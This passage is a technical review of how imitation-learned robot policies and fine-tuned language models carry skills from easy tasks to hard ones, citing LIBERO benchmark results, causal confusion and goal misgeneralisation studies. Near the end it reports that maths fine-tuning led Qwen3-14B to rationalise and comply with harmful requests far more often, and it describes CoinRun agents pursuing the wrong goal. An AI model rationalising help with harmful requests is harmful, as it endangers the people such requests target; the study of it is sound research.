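The premise about fit usually holds. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions, and most of them learn by behaviour cloning. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO* that several VLAs succeed in more than 90% of attempts on LIBERO, the collection of simulated household tasks also used in the chunking experiments.

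The premise about considerations is false in variant C by construction, since no demonstration has an obstacle. In other cases the gap is harder to notice. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made containers in 23 LIBERO tasks heavier, as if they were full. One mug went from 16.5 to 186.1 grams, and the camera image showed it full of coffee. Most of the six VLAs lifted the heavier objects the same way as before and succeeded less often. LIBERO's simulator gives every object the same density, so a mug in the demonstrations always weighed the same and no expert had to lift one more carefully. Three of the policies changed their motion, but Xu traces this to the new wording or the new pixels, because none of them slowed down for heavier objects as people do.

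If the demonstrations leave out something that matters, the argument depends entirely on the third premise. Training would have to select the right rule without any evidence for it. This can happen, for instance, when an engineer builds the right assumption into the network. But training can pick the wrong rule even when the demonstrations contain the relevant situations.

### Causal confusion

Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described such a failure in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a driver brakes for pedestrians, and a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The camera records both the road and the dashboard. A network trained on these recordings can learn either "brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" or "brake if the light is on".

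The rule about the light is almost always right on the recordings. Suppose a recording of 3,000 frames contains ten stops of 30 frames each. The rule is wrong in the first frame of each stop, when the driver has started to brake but the light isn't on yet, and in the first frame after each stop. That is 20 errors, or 99.3% accuracy, and the rule will do just as well on held-out recordings. When the network drives, however, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after it brakes.

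Covering the dashboard fixes this, so the model drives better with less information. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's observations. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a number on the screen. The extra input helped the clones predict the expert's recorded actions, but they generally scored worse when they played the game themselves.

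Their remedy has two stages. During training, a program hides a random subset of the inputs from the network and marks which ones are missing, so that one network learns to imitate the expert from any subset. With ten inputs there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, each a different hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions. For images, another network first reduces the picture to a short list of separate factors. The second stage uses information that the demonstrations lack to find the right subset. It either runs the policy with different subsets and compares the rewards, or asks the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions.

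A test drive on the easy task is enough to detect a policy that waits for the brake light, because that policy fails as soon as it has to drive. In variant C, test runs on the empty table wouldn't distinguish the two rules, since both succeed there every time.

Dropping suspicious inputs doesn't always solve the problem. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider an expert who acts on something the recordings contain only as a noisy measurement. For example, a driver feels how slippery the road is, but the recordings contain only the signal from a wheel-slip sensor. If the next car's sensor has a different error, a clone that relies on it will react wrongly. But if people mostly drive slowly on ice, a clone without the sensor may learn to brake early whenever the car is slow, including in slow traffic on a dry road. Adding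 more demonstrations doesn't correct either error.

Bo and Ghassami instead propose imitating the action the expert would choose most often at a given speed if the roads had their usual mix of conditions. They show how to estimate this action from the noisy measurements under certain assumptions. A new sensor then does no harm, but the policy no longer responds to the state of the road, so it will sometimes be wrong on ice.

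### Goal misgeneralisation

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues studied a related failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One of their tests uses CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and dodging enemies.

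Another experiment uses a maze with keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In testing there were more keys than chests, and the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

These agents learned from reward rather than demonstrations, so the results aren't evidence about behaviour cloning. But the ambiguity has the same form. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" earn the same reward on every training level, just as the two cube rules have the same loss on every demonstration. Switching from cloning to reinforcement learning therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the two goals earn different rewards on some training levels.

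Causal confusion and goal misgeneralisation differ in when the failure appears and what it looks like. A driving policy that relies on the brake light fails on the task it was trained for, and its behaviour looks broken. The CoinRun agent plays its training levels well, and on the new levels it still acts skilfully but pursues the wrong goal. Similarly, no amount of testing on the easy task will reveal the mistake in a policy that has learned "go straight to the spot".

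### VLAs in scenes that separate the rules

Researchers can test which rule a policy has learned by putting it in a scene where the candidate rules lead to different actions. This requires no new demonstrations. LIBERO suits such tests because its 50 demonstrations per task use almost the same layout, and the standard test repeats these layouts with tiny shifts. For the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", the rules "reach for the salad dressing" and "reach for the place where the salad dressing stood" fit the demonstrations about equally well.

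Zhou and colleagues changed the scene and the instruction to test which policy the robot had learned. When they replaced the bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still fetched the salad dressing.

Their benchmark measures how often such failures happen. It changes one thing at a time in LIBERO's four sets of ten tasks. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, list the published results for six VLAs. Averaged over the four sets, the success rates are:

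| Model | Restyled objects | Reworded instruction | Objects in swapped positions | New task in a familiar scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 91% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 21% | 1% |
| X-VLA | 79% | 97% | 1% | 7% |
| MolmoAct | 76% | 86% | 2% | 2% |
| NORA | 71% | 86% | 0% | 0% |

A robot that repeats the motion from the demonstrations will do well if only the objects' appearance or the wording of the instruction changes, because the old motion is still correct, but it will fail if the objects change places or the task is new.

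The last column probably exaggerates the problem, though. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the usual test program takes the instruction from the task file's name, which the benchmark leaves unchanged, so the robot may receive the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal. In an independent re-evaluation of π0.5, the success rate on new tasks was 4% with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. These figures come from an online discussion thread, and Singh and Kanjilal didn't repeat the runs, but the flaw they describe is easy to check. Even 26% is a steep drop for a model that nearly always succeeds on the original tasks.

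The same flaw could make the column for reworded instructions meaningless, since the robot may never have received the new wording. In the re-evaluation, where it did receive the new wording, π0.5 still reached 96%. OpenVLA may handle rewording less well. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the instructions more elaborately in *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8%.

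π0.5 evidently adjusts its movements to where the object is, but only near where the demonstrations put it, so the claim that these models merely replay memorised paths is also too strong in its case. Singh and Kanjilal moved the object that the robot had to pick up progressively further from its usual place. π0.5 succeeded in all 200 attempts with the original layouts, in about 91% of attempts when the object was 7 cm away, about 60% at 14 cm, about 9% at 28 cm and none at 35 cm.

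Fei and colleagues tested ten models with seven kinds of change. Some of the largest drops in success rate came from changes that don't alter the rule. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera was moved, and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Several models, including π0, did about as well with extra objects on the table, but much worse when the target object was in a different place.

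Fei and colleagues also tested how much the models use the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, did about as well on one of the four sets without an instruction as with one. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the original object.

### Why training can ignore the instruction

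Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, explain this with a short calculation. Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. With the logarithmic loss, the lowest loss a policy can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the expert's action, written H(a | v, ℓ) if the policy uses both inputs and H(a | v) if it uses only the image. The difference is the information that the instruction adds about the action, and this can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction itself once the image is known:

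$$0\ \le\ H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\ \le\ H(\ell\mid v)$$

If every scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero and ignoring the instruction doesn't raise a policy's loss. If a scene comes with one instruction 98% of the time and another 2% of the time, H(ℓ | v) is about 0.1, so ignoring the instruction raises the loss by at most 0.1 per decision. With two equally common instructions, the maximum increase is ln 2, or about 0.7.

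The inequality shows that a policy can ignore the instruction and still fit the training data almost as well. It doesn't prove that training will produce such a policy, so Xu and colleagues also assume that training favours the simpler policy, which uses only the image. Fei and colleagues' results are consistent with this assumption. The calculation also suggests collecting demonstrations that pair the same scene with different instructions.

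Xu and colleagues change the training instead. They first train a policy without instructions on half of the data, so that it learns which motions are possible in a scene. Then they freeze most of it and use the other half to train a small added part that takes in the instruction. Since the frozen part has already learned what it can from the image, the added part can reduce the loss mainly by using the instruction. As they acknowledge, this still depends on varied instructions, because otherwise the added part has almost nothing to learn from.

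### Two familiar tasks in a row

A hard task can also require a new rule because it combines two tasks the policy can already do. Zhou and colleagues found that a vision-language-action model (VLA) could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when instructed to do one and then the other.

Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, tested this on five LIBERO tasks that each combine two shorter ones. They trained the policies only on the shorter tasks and ran each combined task 50 times. π0.5 completed 9.6% of the runs, and cosmos-policy, which builds on a video-generation model, completed 2.4%. If each half succeeded independently 90% of the time, 81% of runs would succeed, so the greater length can't explain this result.

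The robots often finished the first half and then hardly moved. In the demonstrations, a run ends when the bowl is on the stove. The training data contain no example of an expert moving from there to the starting position of another task. "Stop when the bowl is in place" and "stop when the whole instruction is complete" fit the short demonstrations equally well.

Zhang and colleagues built a planner that supplies the missing transitions. It works as follows:

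1. A vision-language model, which takes in text and images, proposes the next movement of the gripper, such as a position to move to.
2. A world model, a network that predicts future camera images from the arm's planned poses, generates a video of what would happen.
3. The vision-language model checks the video for problems and corrects the plan.
4. The planner tries out several nearby versions of the movement in the same way, and the robot carries out the best one. A cloned policy can take over for local skills such as grasping.

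This system completed 72% of the combined tasks. A version without the predicted videos, in which the robot carried out the proposals directly, completed 42%. About half of the improvement over π0.5 therefore comes from dividing the task into steps and letting a vision-language model choose the movements, and the other half comes from checking the predicted consequences of those movements.

The planner also comes closest to solving variant C. On a real robot, the predicted video showed that a can would hit the rim of a basket, so the planner raised the gripper. None of its training runs on this task had succeeded, yet it completed 65% of 40 attempts, while π0.5 completed none. The planner didn't need a demonstration of avoiding the rim because it had learned what actions do and could work out which one to take.

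Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem for problems with finitely many situations and actions. Observing an action's effect helps with every task that shares the same physics, whereas a recorded expert action shows what to do in only one task. In the worst case, with K demonstrations spread over C tasks, an imitation learner's average shortfall therefore grows with C/K, up to the largest possible loss. The planner's shortfall doesn't depend on C but shrinks only as 1/√K, so planning does better only when there are many tasks. The result also assumes a way to judge success on a new task, which the vision-language model provides here. The worst case puts imitation at a particular disadvantage because it allows the tasks to have nothing in common except their physics.

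### More varied demonstrations

RageVLA, the system that Singh and Kanjilal built, is still a cloned policy. They changed its training data and its inputs.

To generate the data, a program cuts each demonstration into phases such as approaching, grasping and placing, and links each phase to an object. It then puts the objects in new positions and shifts the gripper's path so that the gripper moves the same way relative to the object. The program replays the result in the simulator and keeps it if the task succeeds. It also moves tasks to other rooms and tables, and a language model rewrites the instructions. This process expanded 50 demonstrations for each of 130 tasks to about 133,000.

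For the inputs, a separate network finds the objects in the camera image and gives the policy a list of their names and positions, with the positions typically off by less than 3 mm. Together, the changes raised success with swapped objects to 59%, compared with 21% for π0.5. On new tasks, RageVLA reached 52%, compared with 26% for π0.5 in the re-evaluation with the correct instruction. When the target object was 28 cm from its usual place, RageVLA succeeded 87% of the time along one side of the table and 50% along the other.

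To check which rule the policy follows, Singh and Kanjilal also shuffled the positions in the list so that each object had another's position, but left the camera images unchanged. In the original layouts, where a memorised path would have worked perfectly, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This is good evidence that the policy goes to the object's listed position.

It learned this rule because the new demonstrations have objects all over the table, so the old shortcut of reaching for the usual place no longer fits them. RageVLA also did poorly where the data lacked variety. The program never changed the colours or textures of objects, and on the longer tasks RageVLA scored only 45% with restyled objects, compared with 92% for π0.5.

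The method can move a demonstrated behaviour to a new place but can't produce one that no expert demonstrated, so it wouldn't help in variant C. If the program placed a second cube in the way and replayed the recorded push, the cubes would collide, the task would fail, and the program would discard the run. Singh and Kanjilal say that RageVLA does not understand goals outside its training distribution. All their results come from simulation and a single training run, and they didn't measure how much the new data and the new inputs each contribute.

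### Separating the motion from the object

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a small, clean version of the problem in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained a real robot arm on two skills, each with one object, for example rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana back by 5 cm. They used 16 demonstrations for each skill-object pair. They then tested it on the swapped pairs, such as rotating the banana.

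An attempt could earn three points: one for the right object, one for the right motion and one for completing the task. These are the average scores over four such scenarios, with 48 attempts per figure:

| Policy | Demonstrated pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OTTER | 93.8% | 30.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 38.2% |
| w²VLA | 95.1% | 91.7% |

OTTER and π0.5 scored roughly 33%, the score for going to the right object and then doing the wrong thing with it. They usually went to the banana and moved it back, as in the demonstrations. The instruction determined which object they went to, but they then repeated the motion demonstrated with that object.

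Tsagkas and colleagues designed the third policy, w²VLA, to prevent this. It receives the names of the object and the skill separately. A frozen vision-language model turns the object's name into a map of where the object is in the image, and the policy processes this map before the skill. During training, the detailed image features are hidden half of the time so that the policy can't rely on an object's appearance to guess the motion. Both the processing order and the hiding are necessary. In one scenario, the full system scored 94% on swapped pairs, compared with 58% without the hiding and 56% when the policy processed the skill before the location.

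The robot has already learned both skills, and only their combination is new. The design handles the combination by assuming that a motion doesn't depend on the object. This assumption holds well enough for rotating a carrot or a banana, but less well for picking up a mug after learning on a bottle, and the robot did fail more often when a new object's shape required a different movement. The map also ties the policy to one camera position. On LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera reduced the success rate of a version of w²VLA from 88.6% to 9.8%.

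### Reasoning models that control the robot

A more radical approach uses no demonstrations. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) starts with Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reasons in writing before it answers. At each step, the model receives the camera images and the arm's position, reasons about the task and outputs the next position of the gripper. A conventional controller then moves the arm. The model learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

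Training raised its success rate on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%, well below π0.5's 96.9%. But its success rate fell much less than π0.5's when the task changed, to 57.4% on new tasks in familiar scenes and 57.5% on tasks with swapped objects. Tang and colleagues compare the figure for new tasks with 0.75% for π0.5, which they took from published results without running the model themselves. The re-evaluated figure of 26% is a fairer comparison, though it is still far below 57.4%.

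RageVLA has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the reasoning model, but does about as well on both tests and much better on the standard tasks. The two papers ran their tests separately, so small differences mean little. On LIBERO-PRO at least, though, reasoning has no clear advantage over well-chosen variety in the demonstrations. The reasoning model does work in a wider range of settings. RageVLA can only recognise LIBERO's own objects, whereas the reasoning model, after some additional training on two tasks in another simulator, completed 18 of 30 attempts at those tasks on a real two-armed robot that wasn't used in its training.

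Most of the model's ability seems to depend on reasoning during the task. Its success rate on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when it was set to reason for about a quarter as long. It had trained only with long reasoning, so the unfamiliar setting may explain part of the drop. GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model that Tang and colleagues used without further training, reached 80.6% with its longest reasoning. But reasoning is slow, and their own model takes about four seconds per movement even on very fast hardware.

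If such a model cleared a blocked path, the rule would come from its general knowledge that solid objects block each other. The rule would be new to the robot's training, but it wouldn't be transfer from easy demonstrations, because there were none. The reward also doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended rule, as the CoinRun agents show.

A cloned policy may still be useful in variant C if another system decides what to do. Tsagkas and colleagues show how a vision-language model could do this by dividing an instruction into commands that each name one skill and one object. For the cubes, the commands might be "push the blue cube aside" and then "push the red cube to the spot". Each is close to something the expert demonstrated, so the policy doesn't need a rule for blocked paths. But it must still get from the end of one command to the start of the next, where π0.5 often stalled,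 without bumping into the blue cube on the way.

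## Language models trained on solutions to easy problems

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To teach it to solve problems, engineers usually collect problems with written solutions and train the model to predict each token of a solution from everything before it. They call this supervised fine-tuning, but it is essentially behaviour cloning, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the horizon T is the length of the solution. For a problem x with the solution a₁, …, a_T, the loss is

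$$-\ln \pi(a_1,\dots,a_T\mid x)\ =\ -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Mistakes can compound here too. If the model writes 7 × 8 = 54 on the second line, the later lines build on 54. The horizon can also be long. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. At that length, the T²ε bound is useless even if the model gets only one token in ten thousand wrong.

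A language model has some advantages over a robot arm. Before fine-tuning, it has learned to predict a huge amount of text, which probably includes textbooks and worked problems at every level, so the easy solutions are never its only demonstrations. It also doesn't have to deal with physics, because each new situation is the previous text plus one token.

The model can also recover from many mistakes, because it can write that an earlier line was wrong and redo it. But fine-tuning teaches this habit only if the solutions contain corrections. Textbook solutions don't, just as the recordings for the ALVINN van had no images from the edge of the road.

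### Why people would train on easy problems

People want language models to solve problems that they can't easily solve themselves, but correct solutions to these problems are expensive to write and hard to check. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note that even people who have a PhD or are working towards one can be wrong up to 40% of the time on some specialised physics problems. The problem of giving a model a good training signal when people struggle to judge its output is known as scalable oversight.

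If training on easy problems carried over to hard ones, people could write solutions to the problems they can solve and rely on transfer for the rest. Experiments can test this only on problems with known answers, so they leave out problems that nobody can reliably answer.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Hase and colleagues gave Llama-2-70b, a model from 2023, either easy or hard example questions with answers and then tested it on hard questions. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

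$$\text{gap recovered}\ =\ \frac{A_{\text{easy}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}}-A_{\text{none}}}$$

Each A is the model's accuracy on hard questions after it is given easy examples, hard examples or none. For example, if the model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test | Gap recovered, with 95% interval |
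|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and maths (MMLU) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| School maths (GSM8k) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Only the ARC result is precise, and the interval for StrategyQA includes zero. But the gap on ARC was small, since the model answered 86% of all ARC questions correctly without examples and 92% with ten examples of mixed difficulty.

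For these results, the model received eight to ten examples in its input and its parameters stayed fixed. Hase and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 160 examples. Fine-tuning on easy examples again recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on every dataset except GSM8k, where transfer looked weaker.

Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. The examples do more than show the answer format, because examples with the same format but different difficulty led to different accuracy.

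They also found that training on easy examples usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions for the same budget, assuming that hard examples cost twice as much. On the MMLU questions, easy examples also gave better results when 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones had wrong answers.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a much less optimistic conclusion. They defined difficulty by how language models perform, using the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They fitted a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

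$$P\ =\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 12% chance if the question is two units harder. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

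Transfer was strongest between groups of similar difficulty and weakened as the gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the easiest group did well on slightly harder questions, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. When the gap was large, accuracy sometimes dropped below its level before fine-tuning. On ARC, training on any one group made almost no difference to accuracy on the others. On GSM8k, Qwen2.5 showed moderate transfer and Llama hardly any.

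### Why the results differ

Kordi and colleagues doubt that human ratings are a good measure of how difficult a question is for a model. One question in their hardest group, written for third graders, asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. In most datasets, human ratings of difficulty were almost unrelated to difficulty for models. A set of questions that are hard for people may therefore contain many that are easy for a model, which would make transfer to that set look better than it is.

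This can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions got harder by each of their main human measures. Easy examples also worked well when they used a difficulty measure based on four smaller language models.

The size of the difficulty gap probably matters more, since the two studies agree about its effect. When Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b on college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. The school questions came from a different dataset, so differences in subject and style may explain some of this drop.

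The two studies also use different baselines. Hase and colleagues compare training on easy examples with training on hard ones, whereas Kordi and colleagues compare fine-tuning with no fine-tuning. Suppose a model scores 40% on hard questions before training, and still scores 40% after training on either easy questions or other hard ones. Kordi and colleagues would report no transfer, while Hase and colleagues would find easy data as good as hard data, even though neither improved the model's score.

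Pretraining and earlier fine-tuning may explain this kind of result. Hase and colleagues got their main results from a model that had only been pretrained, so a few examples could still draw out much of what it had learned. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions and answer questions, so they had less room to improve and more existing ability that training could damage. Training both kinds of model on each of the ten groups, and testing them on a held-out part of the hardest group, could separate these explanations.

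*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory that fits both sets of results. It splits the bound on a fine-tuned model's error into a part that shrinks with more training examples and a part that depends on how much the training and test problems differ. The second part is at most proportional to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p(s) − q(s)| over all kinds of problem s, where p(s) and q(s) are the shares of training and test problems that are of kind s. In the earlier example, cluttered scenes made up 1% of the demonstrations and 40% of the hard task, so the distance is 0.39 regardless of the number of demonstrations.

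Harder training data reduces this distance, but a weak model may not be able to learn from it. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports an example with reinforcement learning instead of cloning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of level 4 problems in a maths collection after training on levels 1 to 3, but only 12.5% after training on levels 1 to 5.

Models also need varied problems when an expert corrects their solutions. In on-policy distillation, a close relative of DAgger, the model writes its own solutions and a teacher model supplies the training signal for each token. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that models trained this way on only very easy or only very hard maths problems generally did worse than models trained on a mixture.

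### When the prompt changes the rule

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a rule change alters the correct answer. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each exactly once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt always stated the current rule.

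The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, released in 2024. After some initial fine-tuning, Chu and colleagues continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation. The table gives the results under the new rules, as the share of card problems solved and the share of single navigation decisions that were correct:

| Task | Before | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
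|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

As in variant C of the cube task, the training examples fit two rules, "a jack counts as 10" and "a jack counts as the value stated in the prompt", because the wording about jacks never changed.

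Both rules also earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone can't explain why the model followed the new rule after reinforcement learning. More likely, reinforcement learning preserved an ability the model already had, while further cloning destroyed it. In text navigation, the model made 80.8% of decisions correctly under the new rule before either kind of further training. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning couldn't restore this ability after too much fine-tuning.

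Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the training prompts cause the failure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. When the prompt renamed the four moves, both models' success rates in Sokoban fell from above 90% to zero.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers using the old ones. The success rate returned to at least 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles but ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

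Giving the moves different random names in each training example fixed this. Both models then solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with names they had never seen. This agrees with the robot experiments, where varying the object positions prevented the robot from relying on a memorised path. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that take images and text. It also looks for an explanation in the data, and filters the training examples to make fine-tuning generalise better.

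### Problems longer than the training examples

Varied prompts don't teach a model to solve longer problems. Lin and colleagues tested this separately by training only on Sokoban puzzles with one box on a 6 × 6 grid and card problems with four cards. The demonstrations either gave only the answer (the next move in Sokoban or the finished formula in the card game) or included written reasoning before it. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

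| Test | Answers only | Answers, varied prompts | Reasoning | Reasoning, varied prompts | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, 6 × 6 (training) | 98% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| One box, 10 × 10 | 64% | 53% | 53% | 74% | 34% |
| Two boxes, 6 × 6 | 35% | 33% | 57% | 58% | 36% |
| Two boxes, 10 × 10 | 19% | 9% | 28% | 40% | 10% |
| Four cards (training) | 61% | 78% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
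| Four cards, some worth 14–19 | 2% | 3% | 80% | 84% | 69% |
| Five cards | 0% | 1% | 26% | 29% | 22% |

Written reasoning helped most when the model had to consider combinations. It raised the success rate with a second box from 35% to 57%, but on a larger grid with one box it helped only when combined with varied prompts. In the card game, written reasoning lets the model try one combination after another before giving the formula, which it can't do if it outputs the formula straight away. A harder problem then mainly requires more attempts of a familiar kind, as in variant A of the cube task.

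The number of attempts can grow very quickly, though. Four cards can be combined in 7,680 ways, counting every order of the cards, choice of operations and placement of brackets, and five cards can be combined in 430,080 ways. This 56-fold increase may be why even the best version in the table solved only 29% of these problems.

The experiment doesn't show that cloning is better than reinforcement learning. The written reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the cloned models benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, reinforcement learning rewarded models for choosing the expert's move, which makes it close to imitation. With Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning scored 37% on five cards, compared with 23% for cloning with written reasoning and varied prompts. Lin and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its average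 score on these same tests, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

Other tests on longer problems had mixed results. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 struggled with simple maths problems that needed more steps than its training examples. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) studied planning problems, for example by training on three-step plans and testing on five-step ones. Training on easy problems improved results on hard ones for every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did best. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), models trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three turns could also solve some scrambled with four or five, but their training included reinforcement learning.

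### From a number game to competition maths

Ren and colleagues found transfer over a much wider gap. They fine-tuned models on about 20,000 solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, generated the solutions, which included long passages of trying, checking and backtracking. The team then tested the models on maths (MATH500 and AIME, a competition for strong high-school students) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

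| Model and training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before fine-tuning | 77.8% | 14.7% | 44.1% |
| Countdown with reasoning | 91.5% | 41.7% | 53.0% |
| Maths problems, final solutions only | 82.4% | 17.0% | 48.3% |
| Maths problems with reasoning | 95.1% | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, before fine-tuning | 53.7% | 1.7% | 20.9% |
| Countdown with reasoning | 54.5% | 2.3% | 25.3% |

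Qwen3-14B did better on the maths tests after training on Countdown, a number game, with full reasoning than after training on real maths problems with only the final solutions. Countdown contains no geometry or algebra, so the model must have already had that knowledge and learned from the game to search and check more persistently. InternLM2.5-20B, which was larger but weaker at the start, gained almost nothing in maths. Pretraining therefore seems to limit how much a model can gain from easy examples.

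The amount of training also affects transfer. After one pass through 20,000 maths solutions with reasoning, Qwen3-14B had improved in maths, but it had improved little or not at all on several other tests and got worse on some. After eight passes, it scored above its starting level on most of them. Granite-4.1-8B, a model from 2026, showed the same dip and recovery. Experiments that stop early can therefore underestimate transfer. But the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse even after long training. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so the results may not hold for them.

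The models' habit of looking for ways around obstacles also carried over to requests they should refuse. After Qwen3-14B was trained on maths problems with reasoning, 67.3% of its responses to harmful requests contained attempts to justify helping, such as calling the request educational. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same problems with only the final solutions, and 6.3% before fine-tuning. The models also complied with harmful requests considerably more often, although the training data contained only maths.

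## How many new demonstrations the harder task needs

If a policy trained on demonstrations of easy tasks fails on the hard task, people can demonstrate the hard task too. Estimates of how many demonstrations this takes vary widely. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) count roughly 175 to 250 per task in three well-known robot systems, including BC-Z from 2022, which used about 26,000 for 100 tasks. They cite an estimate of about 8,000 per task for delicate two-armed tasks, but their own robot learned each of its tasks from one demonstration.

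The number of new demonstrations a harder task needs depends on what the easy demonstrations left out. In variant A of the cube example, an arm that returns to its starting position after each delivery may need no new demonstrations. In variant C, the arm needs some demonstrations in which the path is blocked. The number also depends on how much of what the network has learned still applies, and on the success rate the user wants. Going from 90% to 99% means removing nine tenths of the failures, which tend to come from the rarest situations.

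### Counting the missing situations

Nived Rajaraman and colleagues worked out the case without any reuse in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). Their learner copies the expert's action in every situation that appears in a demonstration, and has no idea what to do in any other. Let S be the number of situations that can come up at each step, T the horizon and n the number of complete demonstrations. For an expert who acts without randomness, the argument goes like this:

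1. A situation that comes up with probability p at a given step is absent from all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The chance that it is absent and then comes up in a new run is p(1 − p)ⁿ. This is never more than about 0.37/n, because common situations are rarely absent and rare ones rarely come up.
3. Adding up over all situations and steps, the policy meets an unfamiliar situation in at most a share 0.37·ST/n of its runs. If this ruins up to T steps, the expected cost is at most 0.37·ST²/n.

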